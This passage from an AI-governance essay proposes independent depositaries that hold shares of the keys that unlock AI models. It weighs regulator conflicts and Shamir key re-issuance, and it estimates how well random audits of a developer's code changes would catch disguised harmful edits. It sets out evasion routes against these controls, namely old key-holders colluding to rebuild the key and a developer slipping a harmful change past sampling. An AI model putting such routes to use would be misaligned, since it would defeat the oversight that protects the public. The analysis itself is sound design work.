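The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that it would be a mistake to let the developer choose its depositary and negotiate the fee, as an ACD does. The regulator could instead appoint each depositary for a fixed term and pay it from a levy on all developers. The regulator would have only two or three candidates to choose from, but a developer could not threaten to take its business elsewhere.

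This would give the regulator a great deal of influence, since it would choose the depositary, set its pay, judge its performance and hold a share of the key. If the regulator and the developer together unlocked a model that later caused a disaster, the regulator would be investigating its own decision. A court or a separate public body could hold the fifth share instead.

Replacing a depositary is also harder than re-registering shares. Shamir showed that the parties can issue new pieces without changing the key, so that pieces from different issues don't work together. But the old pieces still work with one another. If the outgoing depositary secretly kept its two and the developer kept its own two, they could rebuild the key together. Encrypting every registered copy again with a new key and making the machines reject the old key would be safer, but any copy of the old encrypted file would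 remain vulnerable.

### Keeping up with daily engineering

The depositary in the over-limit share purchase had from Monday to Thursday to find the mistake, but a developer can change a model's safeguards and deploy the new version to millions of people within an hour.

Suppose the developer makes 400 changes a day to the software that runs its models, and carefully reviewing each one takes two hours. Reviewing them all would take 100 people. If only 20 of the changes affect keys, exports or safeguards, five people could review those, and another five could check whether the developer had correctly labelled a random 5% of the rest.

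A developer that disguised one harmful change would have a 95% chance of getting it past the random check. If it disguised one every working day, the depositary would have about a 64% chance of catching at least one within 20 working days. The check would therefore be fairly good at exposing repeated changes but would rarely stop a single one.

For the changes that matter most, the depositary would have to approve the software before any machine could get the key to run it. But if the developer finds at 3 a.m. that attackers are using a flaw in its systems, waiting until the depositary's office opens could be more dangerous than skipping the review. The depositary would need either to keep qualified engineers on call all night or to let an emergency fix run for 24 hours, after which the machines would lose the key unless somebody had reviewed the code.
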